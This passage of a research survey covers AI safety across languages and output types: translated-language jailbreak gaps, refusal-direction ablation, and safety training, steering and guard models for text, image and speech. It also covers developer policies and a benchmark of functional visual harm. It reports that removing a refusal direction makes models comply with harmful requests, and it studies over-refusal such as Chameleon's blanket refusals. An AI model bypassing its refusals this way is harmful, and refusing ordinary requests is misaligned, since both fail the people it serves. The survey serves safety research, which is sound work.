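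A test with human raters found smaller differences. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from several countries tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

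Their Cantonese results are a real example of a zero safety gap between languages that still disagree on individual answers. An answer was about as likely to be acceptable in English and unacceptable in Cantonese as the reverse. These disagreements arose mostly because the models gave different answers in the two languages.

### Abilities that outrun safety training

Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training that is mostly in English, given to a model that has already learned many languages from web text in pretraining. They cite an earlier term for this, *mismatched generalization*, which means that safety training fails to cover an area where the model is already capable.

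This explanation implies that a model is most dangerous in a language it knows well enough to give useful instructions but has too little safety data in to refuse reliably. A model that knows no Tajik can't give useful instructions in Tajik, and one with plenty of Tajik safety data will decline harmful requests. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that answers in low-resource languages were more often harmful but also less often relevant to the request. A model that becomes more fluent in a language may therefore become more dangerous in it until it also learns to refuse harmful requests in that language.

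### One refusal direction for many languages

The model might fail to refuse a harmful request because it does not detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but its refusal mechanism does not work in that language. Experiments with refusal directions, which Foo and Lee used on speech, help distinguish these causes.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages. They calculated a refusal direction from the English requests and removed it while models processed requests in the other languages. The models then complied with most harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked nearly as well, raising compliance to about 90 percent or more in the languages where the models had previously refused. Refusal in these languages must depend on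 largely the same internal signal.

The English direction also works to some extent in languages where refusals are rare. Adding it to the activations of Gemma-2-9B lowered compliance in Yoruba from 58 to 28 percent. In Ivanova's test, it lowered compliance from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. The model can evidently refuse in these languages, but harmful requests don't trigger refusal strongly enough.

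Ivanova found that directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik requests were much weaker, and concluded that they don't reliably control refusals in any language tested. But removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25 to 72 percent, which is 63 percent of the possible increase, so that direction has at least some effect on refusals. The prompts were also machine translations, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

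Wang and colleagues suggest that refusals fail when a model doesn't separate harmful from harmless requests clearly enough. They measure this with the *silhouette score*. For each request, let *a* be the average distance between its activations and those of its own group (harmful or harmless), and *b* the average distance to the other group:

- silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

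The average over all requests is close to 1 if the groups are far apart and close to 0 if they overlap.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, complied | Llama, silhouette | Gemma-2-9B, complied | Gemma, silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

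The explanation fits Gemma, where compliance rises each time the score falls. It doesn't fit Llama, which separates Yoruba requests better than German ones but refuses far fewer of the Yoruba requests. Wang and colleagues point out that harmful requests in Yoruba form a tight group, which raises the score even though the group lies close to the harmless one. In Ivanova's results, the score falls from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.1 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir, roughly in line with compliance. Poor separation is probably a large part of the cause, but this score doesn't reliably detect it.

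*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports an even weaker link to English. Harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than 10 percent of the English refusal signal for most combinations of language and model. The paper suggests that the models understand the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. Its evidence for understanding is that literal and culturally adapted versions of a request have very similar representations, but this could also happen if a model understood both versions equally badly.

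### What narrowed the gap

Fine-tuning on a small amount of translated data can make a model much safer in languages other than English. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT translate 50 English examples, about 15 of which were unsafe requests with safe answers, into the nine other languages in their test. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on the resulting 500 examples reduced its average unsafe-output rate outside English from 10.2 to 4.0 percent. When they increased the share of safety examples, the model became safer but did worse on general language tests.

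Safety can also spread to languages that the training doesn't include. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to reduce toxic text in English. The models also became less toxic in other languages. The effect was stronger for languages whose sentences a model represents much like English ones. The study covered only languages with high or medium resources, so it doesn't show that English training would be enough for Bashkir.

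Neuwinger and colleagues combined both approaches on a larger scale. They fine-tuned models on multilingual refusals, harmless answers and general instructions, then applied preference training. Each cell in the table gives the result before training, after fine-tuning and after preference training.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | School maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 67.9% → 68.5% |
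| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 75.6% → 76.2% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 50.3% → 51.4% |

Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in the others. Preference training undid much of the over-refusal, except in Olmo, but recovered very little of the lost maths ability. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that their general instruction data was partly responsible, in which case better data could produce the same safety gains with fewer side effects.

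The evidence that better general ability narrows the gap is weaker. GPT-4 was safer than ChatGPT in low-resource languages, but it may also have had better safety training. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Apertus-70B gave unsafe answers to 13.0 percent of the translated requests, compared with 10.1 percent for the much smaller Apertus-8B.

Filters have the same problem as models, because their developers also need data in every language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that developers claim their newer filters cover up to 119 languages, but much of the filters' multilingual data is machine-translated English.

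### Where the comparison holds

Unified models also have abilities that go beyond their safety training. They learn to make images by training on large collections of pictures, while most of their safety examples, if any, are text. Averages are misleading for both languages and output types. BAGEL's overall image results hid much worse results for self-harm, just as ChatGPT's average across languages hid worse results in Bengali.

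Safety is also hardest to measure where the model performs worst. Vij and colleagues found more incoherent answers in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and incoherent answers are as hard to score as garbled pictures. Their judge model disagreed with human raters on 19 percent of the Japanese answers, often because it accepted harmful answers that began with a warning.

Translating a request preserves its meaning better than turning it from text into a picture. If the first-aid instructor asks for the accident scene in Bengali, the answer should contain the same facts as in English. A picture has to show details that weren't in the request, such as how much of the bone is visible. Deng and colleagues could match requests across languages so easily because translation preserves meaning well. Translation isn't perfect, though. One copyright request in the joint test became harmless when the Canadian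 team judged it under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's works were no longer protected there.

That example is an exception, and norms rarely need to differ by language. Local custom may affect how a model refuses, and Vij and colleagues observed that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi were less direct. But a model rarely has good reason to answer the instructor in English and refuse in Bengali. So a gap between languages is nearly always a fault, while a gap between text and images may reflect a sensible difference in the rules.

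The most important difference between the language gap and the image gap is that a language model can refuse in any language, while many image generators have a separate decoder that cannot refuse. The language model can do this because it chooses every word from the same vocabulary, whatever the language. Someone who wants a harmful answer in Tajik also usually asks in Tajik, which makes the harm harder for the model to recognise, whereas a harmful picture can be requested in plain English, which the model understands well. The language gap therefore seems to come mainly from failing to recognise harm. With images, the main problem may be that the model recognises the harm but doesn't act on it.

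### What this predicts for speech and images

Speech should behave much like a well-covered language, because spoken and written requests largely share one refusal mechanism in the same backbone. The evidence mostly supports this. The models in VoxSafeBench kept nearly all their refusals of plainly harmful requests in speech, and VoiceChat refused such requests after training with only a small share of safety data. But a good average can hide weak cases, such as Gemini repeating credentials aloud.

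The language results suggest that a small amount of image safety data should make a model's image outputs much safer. This looks plausible for models that can decline in words, since Janus-Pro refused most plainly worded requests for pictures of feet after training on a small set of examples. However, neither that experiment nor BAGEL's training on impossible edits involved harmful content.

Safety is less likely to spread from text to images without image examples than the language results suggest, since few of the facts that Gao and colleagues edited in text appeared in the models' pictures. Better general ability is even less likely to help by itself, since the open models that drew best in Uni-SafeBench also produced the most unsafe pictures.

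Leng and colleagues' Chinese prompts are a small test of how the two gaps differ. Language models usually become less safe in a language they know less well, but Janus, Janus-Pro and VILA-U drew fewer unsafe pictures from the Chinese prompts than from the English ones. These models probably didn't refuse to draw unsafe pictures even in English, so understanding the Chinese prompts less well only made them worse at drawing what was asked for.

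## Should safety be trained once or for each kind of output?

Developers should probably do some of both. They can train a unified model's decision to refuse once, with examples for every output modality, and then work separately on harms that only pictures or voices can cause. The evidence for this is indirect, because no published method appears to train a unified model for safety in both text and pictures and then measure both. Most related studies vary the input and grade only the text output.

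Developers have five main options, which they can combine.

| Option | What the developer changes | What published tests mostly cover |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data in text only | The text backbone | Requests with pictures, written answers |
| One data set for all outputs | The whole model | Very little so far |
| Separate training of a generator | The part that makes pictures or speech | Generated pictures |
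| Steering | The activations while the model runs | Requests with pictures, video or sound, written answers |
| One guard model | Nothing in the model itself | Content of any kind, from users or from models |

### Safety data in text only

The option that takes the least work is to teach the text backbone to refuse written requests and rely on this carrying over. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, tested how well this works for models that take pictures as input but answer only in text. They first examined four older safety tests that pair pictures with questions. A judge model still labelled nearly all the harmful pairs as harmful when it was given only the question, so a model could refuse them without understanding the picture. On one of these tests, text-only training raised the share of safe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, from 51 to 96 percent, compared with 99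 percent for training with pictures.

Hu and colleagues then built 2,241 pairs in which the question sounds innocent and only the picture reveals the danger. In one pair, the picture shows drugs and syringes, and the user asks how much to use for fast results. The table gives the share of answers that refused or included a warning after training on examples of safe answers.

| Model | Before | Text-only training | Training with pictures |
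|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

Training with pictures worked better for all three models, and Hu and colleagues recommend it when the text doesn't reveal the harm. But text-only training achieved 83 percent of the improvement in Qwen2-VL, 50 percent in the smaller LLaVA and 31 percent in the larger LLaVA. The two kinds of training used different data sets, so the pictures may not explain the whole difference.

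Both kinds of training made Qwen2-VL less capable. On MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, its score fell from 53.8 to 46.5 after text-only training and to 30.3 after training with pictures. On MMMU, which tests college-level knowledge, text-only training lowered the score more. VLSBench contains no harmless image-text pairs, so we can't tell how much of the extra safety comes from over-refusal.

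A safety instruction in the prompt made LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers safer than any training method did. With the instruction, 44.5 percent of its answers to a sample of 500 pairs were safe, compared with 35.5 percent on the full set for the best training method. A prompt that allowed BAGEL to decline impossible edits had a similar effect. Some models may be capable of much more caution than they show by default.

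These results concern inputs, but they also suggest when text-only training should help with image outputs. If the first-aid instructor asks in plain words for a photorealistic open fracture, the text describes the image. A backbone that has learned to recognise such requests has enough information to decline, provided it has a way to do so. If the instructor uploads two harmless pictures and asks the model to combine them, the harm may appear only in the result. Lee and colleagues found GPT-5 less safe when combining images than when handling direct requests.

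### One data set for every output

A developer can also put requests for text, pictures and speech in one data set and pair each with the right response, which may be a full answer, a safer version or a refusal. In a single-stream model like Janus-Pro, this fits into ordinary training. The training examples follow a harmful request for a picture with the first word of a refusal, and a harmless one with the start-of-image token. A model with a separate image mode first needs a step that determines whether it generates an image, like the one Shi and colleagues added to BAGEL.

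Meta's Chameleon, from 2024, which represents both words and pictures as tokens, is an early example of safety training on mixed content. Peng and colleagues found 99.3 percent of its answers safe, the highest score in Uni-SafeBench. But it scored only 0.245 on MMBench, a general test of questions about pictures, compared with 0.838 for BAGEL. That was the lowest result of any model they tested.

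A possible sign of what went wrong is that Chameleon explicitly refused 46 percent of the harmful written requests but 93 to 99 percent of the harmful questions that came with a picture. The 93 percent is for questions where the danger comes from combining the picture and the words. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image explicitly refused only 13 percent of those questions, but 91 percent of its answers to them were safe.

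Given the MMBench result, it is more likely that Chameleon had learned to refuse any request containing a picture than that it was unusually good at spotting such combinations. Peng and colleagues call this kind of blanket refusal indiscriminate refusal. Weak image understanding may also have lowered the MMBench score. Chameleon did about as well as Janus-Pro on written knowledge questions (0.508 against 0.495), so it was not a poor model in every respect.

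Chameleon's over-refusal doesn't show that shared training fails, because a better balance of harmless and harmful pictures in the training data might have prevented it. Peng and colleagues also couldn't test the images Chameleon generates, because that feature was unavailable.

The other evidence covers only one kind of output at a time. The results for Janus-Pro's pictures of feet, BAGEL's impossible edits and VoiceChat's spoken requests suggest that a model can learn refusals for one kind of output fairly easily. None of these experiments tested whether one data set could teach refusals for several kinds without making the model too cautious in any of them.

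A method developed for image quality might be a useful starting point. *UniGRPO* (2026) trains BAGEL's written reasoning and image generation together, using a reward for the finished image. Before this training, BAGEL's reasoning sometimes drifted away from the image and didn't consistently improve it. Afterward, the reasoning guided image generation more closely, and the images looked better and matched the prompts better.

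A developer could add a safety score to that reward. This might help with the weakness that Gao and colleagues found in BLIP3o-4B, which often wrote down an edited fact but failed to draw it. The reward would also have to penalise refusals of harmless requests, since the model could otherwise get a high safety score by refusing every request.

### Changing the image generator

Two methods from June 2026 come closest to safety training for unified models, but both target only images. They remove harmful content from models that generate images token by token, and neither teaches the model to refuse.

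Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviate*, start with a frozen copy of the model, which draws a picture containing the unwanted concept. At every image token, the frozen copy calculates the logits twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. If *c* is a token's logit with the prompt, *e* its logit without the prompt, and *η* the strength of the removal, the target is:

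- target logit = *e* − *η*(*c* − *e*)

A second copy of the model then learns to match the target probabilities at every position in the picture. If the prompt raises a token's logit from 1 to 3 and *η* is 1, the target logit is −1. This token becomes about 55 times less likely than before, relative to tokens that the prompt doesn't affect.

Both calculations must use the same partly drawn picture. When the researchers used two different pictures, the targets became unstable, and training removed much of the drawing ability of Liquid, a unified model, well before it removed the test concept, Coca-Cola. Training on the whole picture began to remove the concept within 20 steps, while training on single tokens had removed nothing after 40.

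On a test designed to bring back removed nudity, the detection score for Liquid's pictures fell from 91.58 to 3.15. Brands almost disappeared from the pictures of all three models tested (Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro), and Shakibania and colleagues report that the models stayed useful overall. They explain that methods for removing concepts from text don't transfer easily to pictures because a picture can consist of thousands of tokens, whose order encodes their position, and the tokens only make sense when the decoder combines them.

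*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) changes the codebook, a table in which each image token has its own list of numbers. The unified model provides its own feedback:

1. The model draws pictures from a set of prompts and judges which ones are harmful.
2. It rewrites the prompts behind the harmful pictures, replacing the unsafe terms and changing as little else as possible.
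3. The researchers compare the codebook entries that the model uses for the harmful and the safe prompts, and find the main directions in which they differ.
4. They remove those directions from the whole codebook.
5. They fine-tune the codebook to restore image quality, but only along directions that hardly differ between harmful and safe prompts.

If *W* is the codebook, the columns of *V* are the harmful directions and *λ* is the strength of the removal, the fourth step is:

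- new codebook = *W* − *λWVV*ᵀ

The researchers repeat the process until the pictures stop improving. They applied it to five unified models, including versions of Janus and VILA-U, and found that several rounds removed harmful content better than a single round with the same amount of data. One *V* can include directions for several kinds of harm, such as sexual content and violence.

The codebook method avoids the cost of human labels, but it can't remove harm that the model doesn't recognise in its own pictures. Lee and colleagues reported modest self-awareness scores, which are an imperfect measure but still a reason to check the method with an independent judge.

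Editing the generator also fixes failures that refusal training would miss. For example, a model asked for a painting of a beautiful woman might produce a nude. The request is harmless, so refusing it would be wrong, and the developer has to change what the model draws.

The corresponding risk is that the model alters harmless pictures. *Obliviate* also removes gory content, so the generator may leave the blood out of the instructor's diagram. It would do the same for someone who wants to shock people, because the change doesn't depend on the user's purpose. Counting refusals would not detect this problem, so researchers would have to check whether sensitive but legitimate pictures still contain what the user needs.

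### Separate labels for text and images

Even shared training needs labels, and a label for a text may be wrong for the picture made from it. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, measured how often this happens. They had a language model rewrite harmless captions around harmful concepts, had an image generator illustrate the new captions, and labelled each caption and picture separately.

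| | Safe picture | Unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|
| Safe caption | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Unsafe caption | 30.5% | 52.3% |

In 39 percent of the pairs, only the caption or only the picture was unsafe. Harmful captions led to a safe picture 37 percent of the time. Poppi and colleagues give the examples of a caption about fraud that produces a harmless office scene and a harmless caption about an operating room that produces disturbing surgical images. The instructor's accident scene is similar to the second example.

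The proportions would differ for ordinary requests, because the language model's captions were all meant to be harmful. Some pictures may also be safe only because the generator failed to draw the harmful part. Still, a developer who copied the "unsafe" label to every generated caption and picture would mislabel about 28 percent of them.

ShieldCLIP uses the separate labels to retrain CLIP, an encoder that represents text and pictures in a shared space. Some image generators use CLIP to encode prompts, and some chat models use it to encode pictures. The training leaves the representations of safe content almost unchanged and moves those of unsafe content towards harmless counterparts. If only the picture is unsafe, only its representation moves. If the text is unsafe too, both representations move, and an extra training term keeps them consistent with each other.

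Poppi and colleagues tested the encoder with two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, and with LLaVA, which writes about pictures. They report fewer harmful outputs in both settings than with earlier safety-trained encoders. ShieldCLIP therefore covers image and text outputs, but in separate systems that share an encoder. It works by changing how those systems represent their inputs. In a unified model that passes its own representations to the image generator, developers would have to apply the idea to those representations instead.

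### Steering with a refusal direction

Steering is attractive for unified models because it requires no safety examples with pictures or sound. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* proposes MARS, a method that takes a refusal direction from written requests and strengthens it when a model processes pictures or video.

The simple version of this refuses too much. At one layer of Gemma 3, it made the model refuse 96.4 percent of safe pictures. Pictures in general, harmful or not, tended to push the activations towards refusal. MARS corrects for this with plain, randomly coloured images, which have no meaning but still have the general effect of a picture. If *x* is the activation, *m* the average activation for the coloured images and *r* the refusal direction, the method calculates:

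- *s* = max(0, (*x* − *m*) · *r*) *r*
- new activation = *x* + *αs*

When the corrected activation points away from refusal, *s* is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, *α* sets the size of the push, which is limited by how close the activation lies to typical activations for accepted or refused text. The largest reported gain was 59.4 percent more refusals by Qwen3-VL on a set of deceptive video requests. The paper also reports that the tested models kept their general abilities.

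*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why steering can help. The researchers converted the AdvBench requests into pictures, speech and video without changing the content. Qwen2.5-Omni refused more than 90 percent of requests in any single form, but only about 75 percent when a request was spread over two forms, such as text and a picture. The refusal signal for the combined requests had broadly the same direction as the signal for text, but was only 45 to 72 percent as strong. Their method, OmniSteer, learns how much to strengthen the signal for each request. It raised the average refusal rate of three models from 69.9 to 91.2 percent and largely preserved their answers to harmless requests.

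Both studies measure written refusals, so their results concern inputs. Strengthening the refusal direction might well help a single-stream model choose words instead of the start-of-image token. If a model's image generator starts automatically, the model can't refuse this way, and a developer would need a direction that makes the image itself safer. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* translates such directions from a language model for use in image generators.

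### One guard model

A guard model checks everything that goes into or comes out of the generating model against one set of rules, and leaves the generating model unchanged. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained two guard models from the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, using more than 210,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. Given a policy and some content, the guard labels the content safe or unsafe, lists the rules it breaks and explains the decision. Larger models wrote the explanations used in training.

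Zhu and colleagues tested the guards on 15 benchmarks and report leading results for all four kinds of content. They also tested whether a guard can apply what it learns about safety to kinds of content missing from its training. The benchmarks included video with text and sound with text, while the only combination in the training data was pictures with text. It matters more to developers whether a guard handles a new output modality well enough from the first day of use, and this kind of test measures that more directly than an average score does.

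A guard can check outputs as well as inputs, and one of the picture benchmarks contains generated images. But one of the two sound benchmarks consists of written requests and answers converted to speech, so it mostly measures whether the guard processes the words correctly. It can't show whether the guard would flag the instructor's accident narration in a real paramedic's voice. A single guard also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because it may apply the same rule accurately to text but poorly to pictures.

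### Weighing shared and separate training

Shared training has a clear advantage when the same request is harmful in every form of output. One set of examples can teach the model what the request means and why to decline it. The refusal directions for text, images and speech are similar, which suggests that much of this learning should carry over between them. Shared training should also need less data, and an auditor could examine one model with matched requests instead of working out how several separately trained parts interact.

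Those who favour separate training can reply that a consistent policy doesn't require shared parameters. Several teams can follow the same written rules, as long as someone compares their results. Shared training also allows one error to affect every kind of output. If the backbone fails to recognise a harmful expression, the model may produce unsafe text, images and speech about it.

The best argument for separate training is that the harms differ. A safe caption can lead to an unsafe picture, and a model can speak safe words in someone else's voice. The difficulty of adapting text methods to pictures shows that the generators also work differently. Separate changes may also interfere less with other abilities. For example, editing Janus's image codebook should not change its written answers to written requests. There is less reason to expect this of Liquid, which uses the same network for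 words and image tokens.

But a separately trained generator gets little information about why the user wants a picture. The language model can take into account that the instructor teaches first aid, and offer a labelled diagram. If all gore has been removed from the generator, it can't make that exception. Removal is therefore best suited to content that no ordinary purpose would justify, such as sexual images of children, while decisions about wounds and weapons need to take the request into account.

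An experiment could show how much of that decision a model has to learn separately for each output. Researchers could add a step in which a unified model decides whether to draw, then train two copies on the same number of safety examples, one with only written answers and the other with both written answers and pictures. They would then give both copies matched requests, including harmless ones, and compare unsafe outputs, over-refusal and image quality. If the text-only copy refused to draw harmful pictures nearly as often as the other copy, developers could focus mostly on text and reserve picture examples for cases where the harm isn't clear from the words.

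## Should words, pictures and voices follow the same rules?

The rules for text, images and audio should have the same reasons behind them, but some of the limits should differ. Stricter limits make the most sense for images and audio that could pass as recordings of real people or events. Instructions give little reason for different limits, since they can do similar damage whether a model writes them, speaks them or draws them as a diagram. OpenAI's and Google's published rules partly follow this pattern, though the companies rarely explain why a limit depends on the type of output.

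### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) restrict what people may do with its products. The current version, which takes effect on 20 November 2026, keeps the approach OpenAI adopted in October 2025 of applying one set of policies to all its products. Google's undated *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* describe what the model should avoid producing. The table compares the two documents on five subjects.

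| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Different limits by output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | No non-consensual intimate content, sexual violence or sexualisation of minors | No explicit sexual acts, whether described or depicted | No |
| Gore | No graphic violence for minors | No excessive blood, gore or injuries, whether described or depicted | No |
| Real people | No confusing use of a person's likeness without consent, including a photorealistic image or voice | No malicious attacks, bullying or threats | Yes, at OpenAI |
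| Hateful symbols | Not mentioned, but no hate-based violence | Not mentioned, but no dehumanising statements | No |
| Dangerous instructions | No help with weapons or illicit goods | No instructions for self-harm, no guides for building weapons | No |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, has a separate rule for adults that restricts erotica and extreme gore in text, audio and visual content, with exceptions for contexts such as science, history, news and creative work. OpenAI last updated the document in August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to this rule. Google also considers educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses.

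Both companies' written policies treat gore in text and images alike, but a word like "excessive" is open to interpretation. Neither document specifies whether a paragraph about an open fracture becomes excessive at the same point as a photorealistic picture of one, so two teams could follow the same sentence and set very different limits.

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* prohibits using the company's image and video tools to mislead people, which includes hiding that AI made the picture. OpenAI's usage policies also ban deceit and fraud in writing, but they have no general ban on hiding that AI wrote a text. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) makes less of a distinction between formats, since it bans deceiving others by claiming that a human alone created something, whatever form it takes.

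When ChatGPT's new image generator launched in 2025, it blocked prompts that named certain artists but allowed the styles of studios, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. The usage policies have no matching rule for prose that imitates a particular novelist. OpenAI also decided to allow hateful symbols such as swastikas in educational or cultural contexts. This moved the image rule closer to the text rule, since most people would treat the word "swastika" in a history essay in much the same way.

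The strictest published limits concerned video. Until OpenAI withdrew its video product Sora in April 2026, every Sora video carried visible and invisible marks of its origin, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that anyone who uploaded a picture of a person had to declare that the person had consented. In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI also described much stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content in videos whose subject appeared to be under 18.

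Other developers are harder to compare because they concentrate on fewer outputs. Runway is best known for video, but its *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes tests for child sexual abuse material across text, images, video and audio. Midjourney bans images made for political campaigns, according to the rules quoted in ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. OpenAI, a general-purpose developer, has a similar rule that bans political campaigning in every form, so the restriction is not unique to image companies.

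### Pictures and voices that pass as evidence

The best argument for stricter rules is that people treat photographs and recordings as evidence. The philosopher Kendall Walton's influential explanation, in his 1984 article *Transparent Pictures*, is that we literally see the past through photographs, much as we see distant things through a telescope.

Walton's reason is that a photograph depends on what was in front of the lens, whatever the photographer believes, while a drawing or description follows its maker's beliefs. If an explorer hallucinates a dinosaur, he may sketch it or write about it, but his camera will record an empty clearing. A photographer can still mislead by choosing the angle or the moment.

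In 2004, Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin rejected the view that we see through photographs. They argued that photographs give us information about how things looked, but not about where those things are in relation to us. The disagreement hardly matters for safety rules, since photographs are good evidence on either view.

A generated picture depends on a prompt and training data rather than on a scene in front of a lens, so it is not transparent in Walton's sense. The danger is that it looks as though it shows a real scene. The same is true of a cloned voice, which sounds as though a particular person once said the words.

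Regina Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) extends the argument from single fakes to trust in testimony. It describes two ways in which recordings support testimony. People can use a recording to correct what a witness claims, and they describe public events more carefully because they know a recording might turn up. If convincing fakes become common, recordings lose both roles, and even people who never saw a particular fake have less reason to trust testimony.

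One can reply that people relied on testimony for centuries before cameras existed, and that photographers have always been able to fake pictures. But societies without recordings have other ways of checking what people say, and those may not come back quickly. Marks of origin might restore some of the lost trust, although a screenshot usually drops the metadata stored with a file.

The evidence argument supports stricter rules for only some pictures and audio. It applies to a photorealistic picture of a bombed hospital but hardly at all to a watercolour of one. In audio, it applies to a real person's voice or a supposed emergency call, but much less to an audiobook narrator.

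### Faces, shocks and lost context

Pictures can also show an identifiable person. A name in a written story identifies someone more surely than a face does, but a realistic picture makes it look as if the person took part. Readers of a written sexual fantasy about a named colleague know that somebody made it up, though it is still a serious wrong. A realistic picture appears to show her body, and she may have to convince people that it isn't hers. A cloned voice can similarly make it seem that someone confessed to something or insulted somebody.

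Another argument is that pictures and sounds reach people before they can decide whether to look or listen. A reader who dislikes the first line about a leg wound can stop, but a viewer has already seen the wound. This is a good reason to protect people who come across a picture by accident, but a much weaker reason to refuse someone who asked for it. A warning or a blurred preview would usually be enough, and a voice assistant could ask whether anyone else is listening before it narrates something upsetting.

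People can also easily share a picture without its context, such as the first-aid instructor's picture without the course notes. They can quote a sentence out of context too, but a sentence can at least include some of that context, such as the fact that the casualty is an actor. A picture needs a caption for that, and the next person to share it can crop the caption out.

Shared pictures can embarrass the developer as well. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims. A shocking picture probably makes a better news story than a shocking paragraph, so a company has a commercial reason to be stricter with pictures even when they do no more harm than text. Outsiders can't easily tell that motive apart from concern for the people affected.

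### What stricter rules can miss

Critics of separate rules can point out that text is often more dangerous than pictures. It can hold a long procedure with exact quantities, and the user can copy it, search it and ask about the step that went wrong. A written or spoken conversation can also respond to one person's doubts, which a poster can't. A developer that monitors pictures more closely than text may therefore put much of its effort into the less dangerous output.

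Art and journalism also need disturbing pictures. In 2016, Facebook removed Nick Ut's famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then restored it after protests. A rule based only on what a picture shows would wrongly block pictures like this one.

Ut's photograph is of limited use as an argument about generated pictures, because it matters as a record of a real attack that he witnessed, and no generated picture could replace it. A newspaper has a strong case for using AI to enlarge or caption the photograph, but a weak one for using AI to produce a new picture in its style. Artists, novelists and teachers don't need a picture to be a record of anything, so they lose the most when an image filter blocks pictures because they show blood.

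The third objection is that separate rules encourage people to get around a refusal by asking for another type of output. If a model declines to draw something but describes it in detail, the user has most of what they need to get it drawn elsewhere. This objection is strong only when the second output does the same harm the first would have done. For example, someone who is refused written instructions for a weapon but gets them as an infographic has completely evaded the rule. A novelist who is refused a photorealistic death scene can still be given a written one without defeating the rule, which exists to prevent fake photographs.

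### Harmful pictures that show nothing shocking

Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested that second case in *FVH-Bench*, published in October 2026. They studied what they call functional visual harm, the risk that comes from what a picture enables and not only from what it shows. One example is a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medication. It contains no blood or nudity, and its childlike style may make the advice seem normal.

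The benchmark has 669 requests, which the researchers sort by the way the picture would do harm:

- action enablement, such as a diagram that helps someone carry out a dangerous procedure
- evidence fabrication, such as a false record or credential
- interface simulation, such as a screenshot of a chat that never took place
- authority mimicry, which makes a claim appear to come from an institution or an expert
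- persuasive packaging, which makes a harmful message attractive to a particular audience

Each request also belongs to one of ten risk domains, including chemical and biological risks, medical misinformation, financial fraud and hate. AI agents based on GPT-5.4 drafted 750 candidate requests. Five people reviewed each candidate that passed an automated check, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least four accepted it.

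Zhu and colleagues sent the requests to 11 image generators. Three judge models then scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how fully it realised the requested harm and how usable it would be. The table shows six of the generators.

| Image generator | Requests refused | Pictures scoring above 4 for harm | Average usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.4% | 94.6% | 4.20 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.0% | 78.6% | 4.18 |
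| Nano Banana Pro | 2.5% | 85.6% | 4.06 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.0% | 62.5% | 3.84 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.5% | 38.4% | 3.73 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.4% | 16.6% | 3.46 |

GPT Image 2 refused more often than any other generator, but still refused only about 36 of the 669 requests. It also produced the most complete harmful pictures. The written rules can't explain such low refusal rates, because OpenAI bans fraud and help with weapons in every form, and Google bans guides for building weapons. OpenAI had also listed weapon schematics among its image generator's risks in the March 2025 document describing its chain of safeguards. The problem lies in how the rules are enforced. OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 also suggest this, since the filters caught almost everything sexual but missed more of the wrongdoing.

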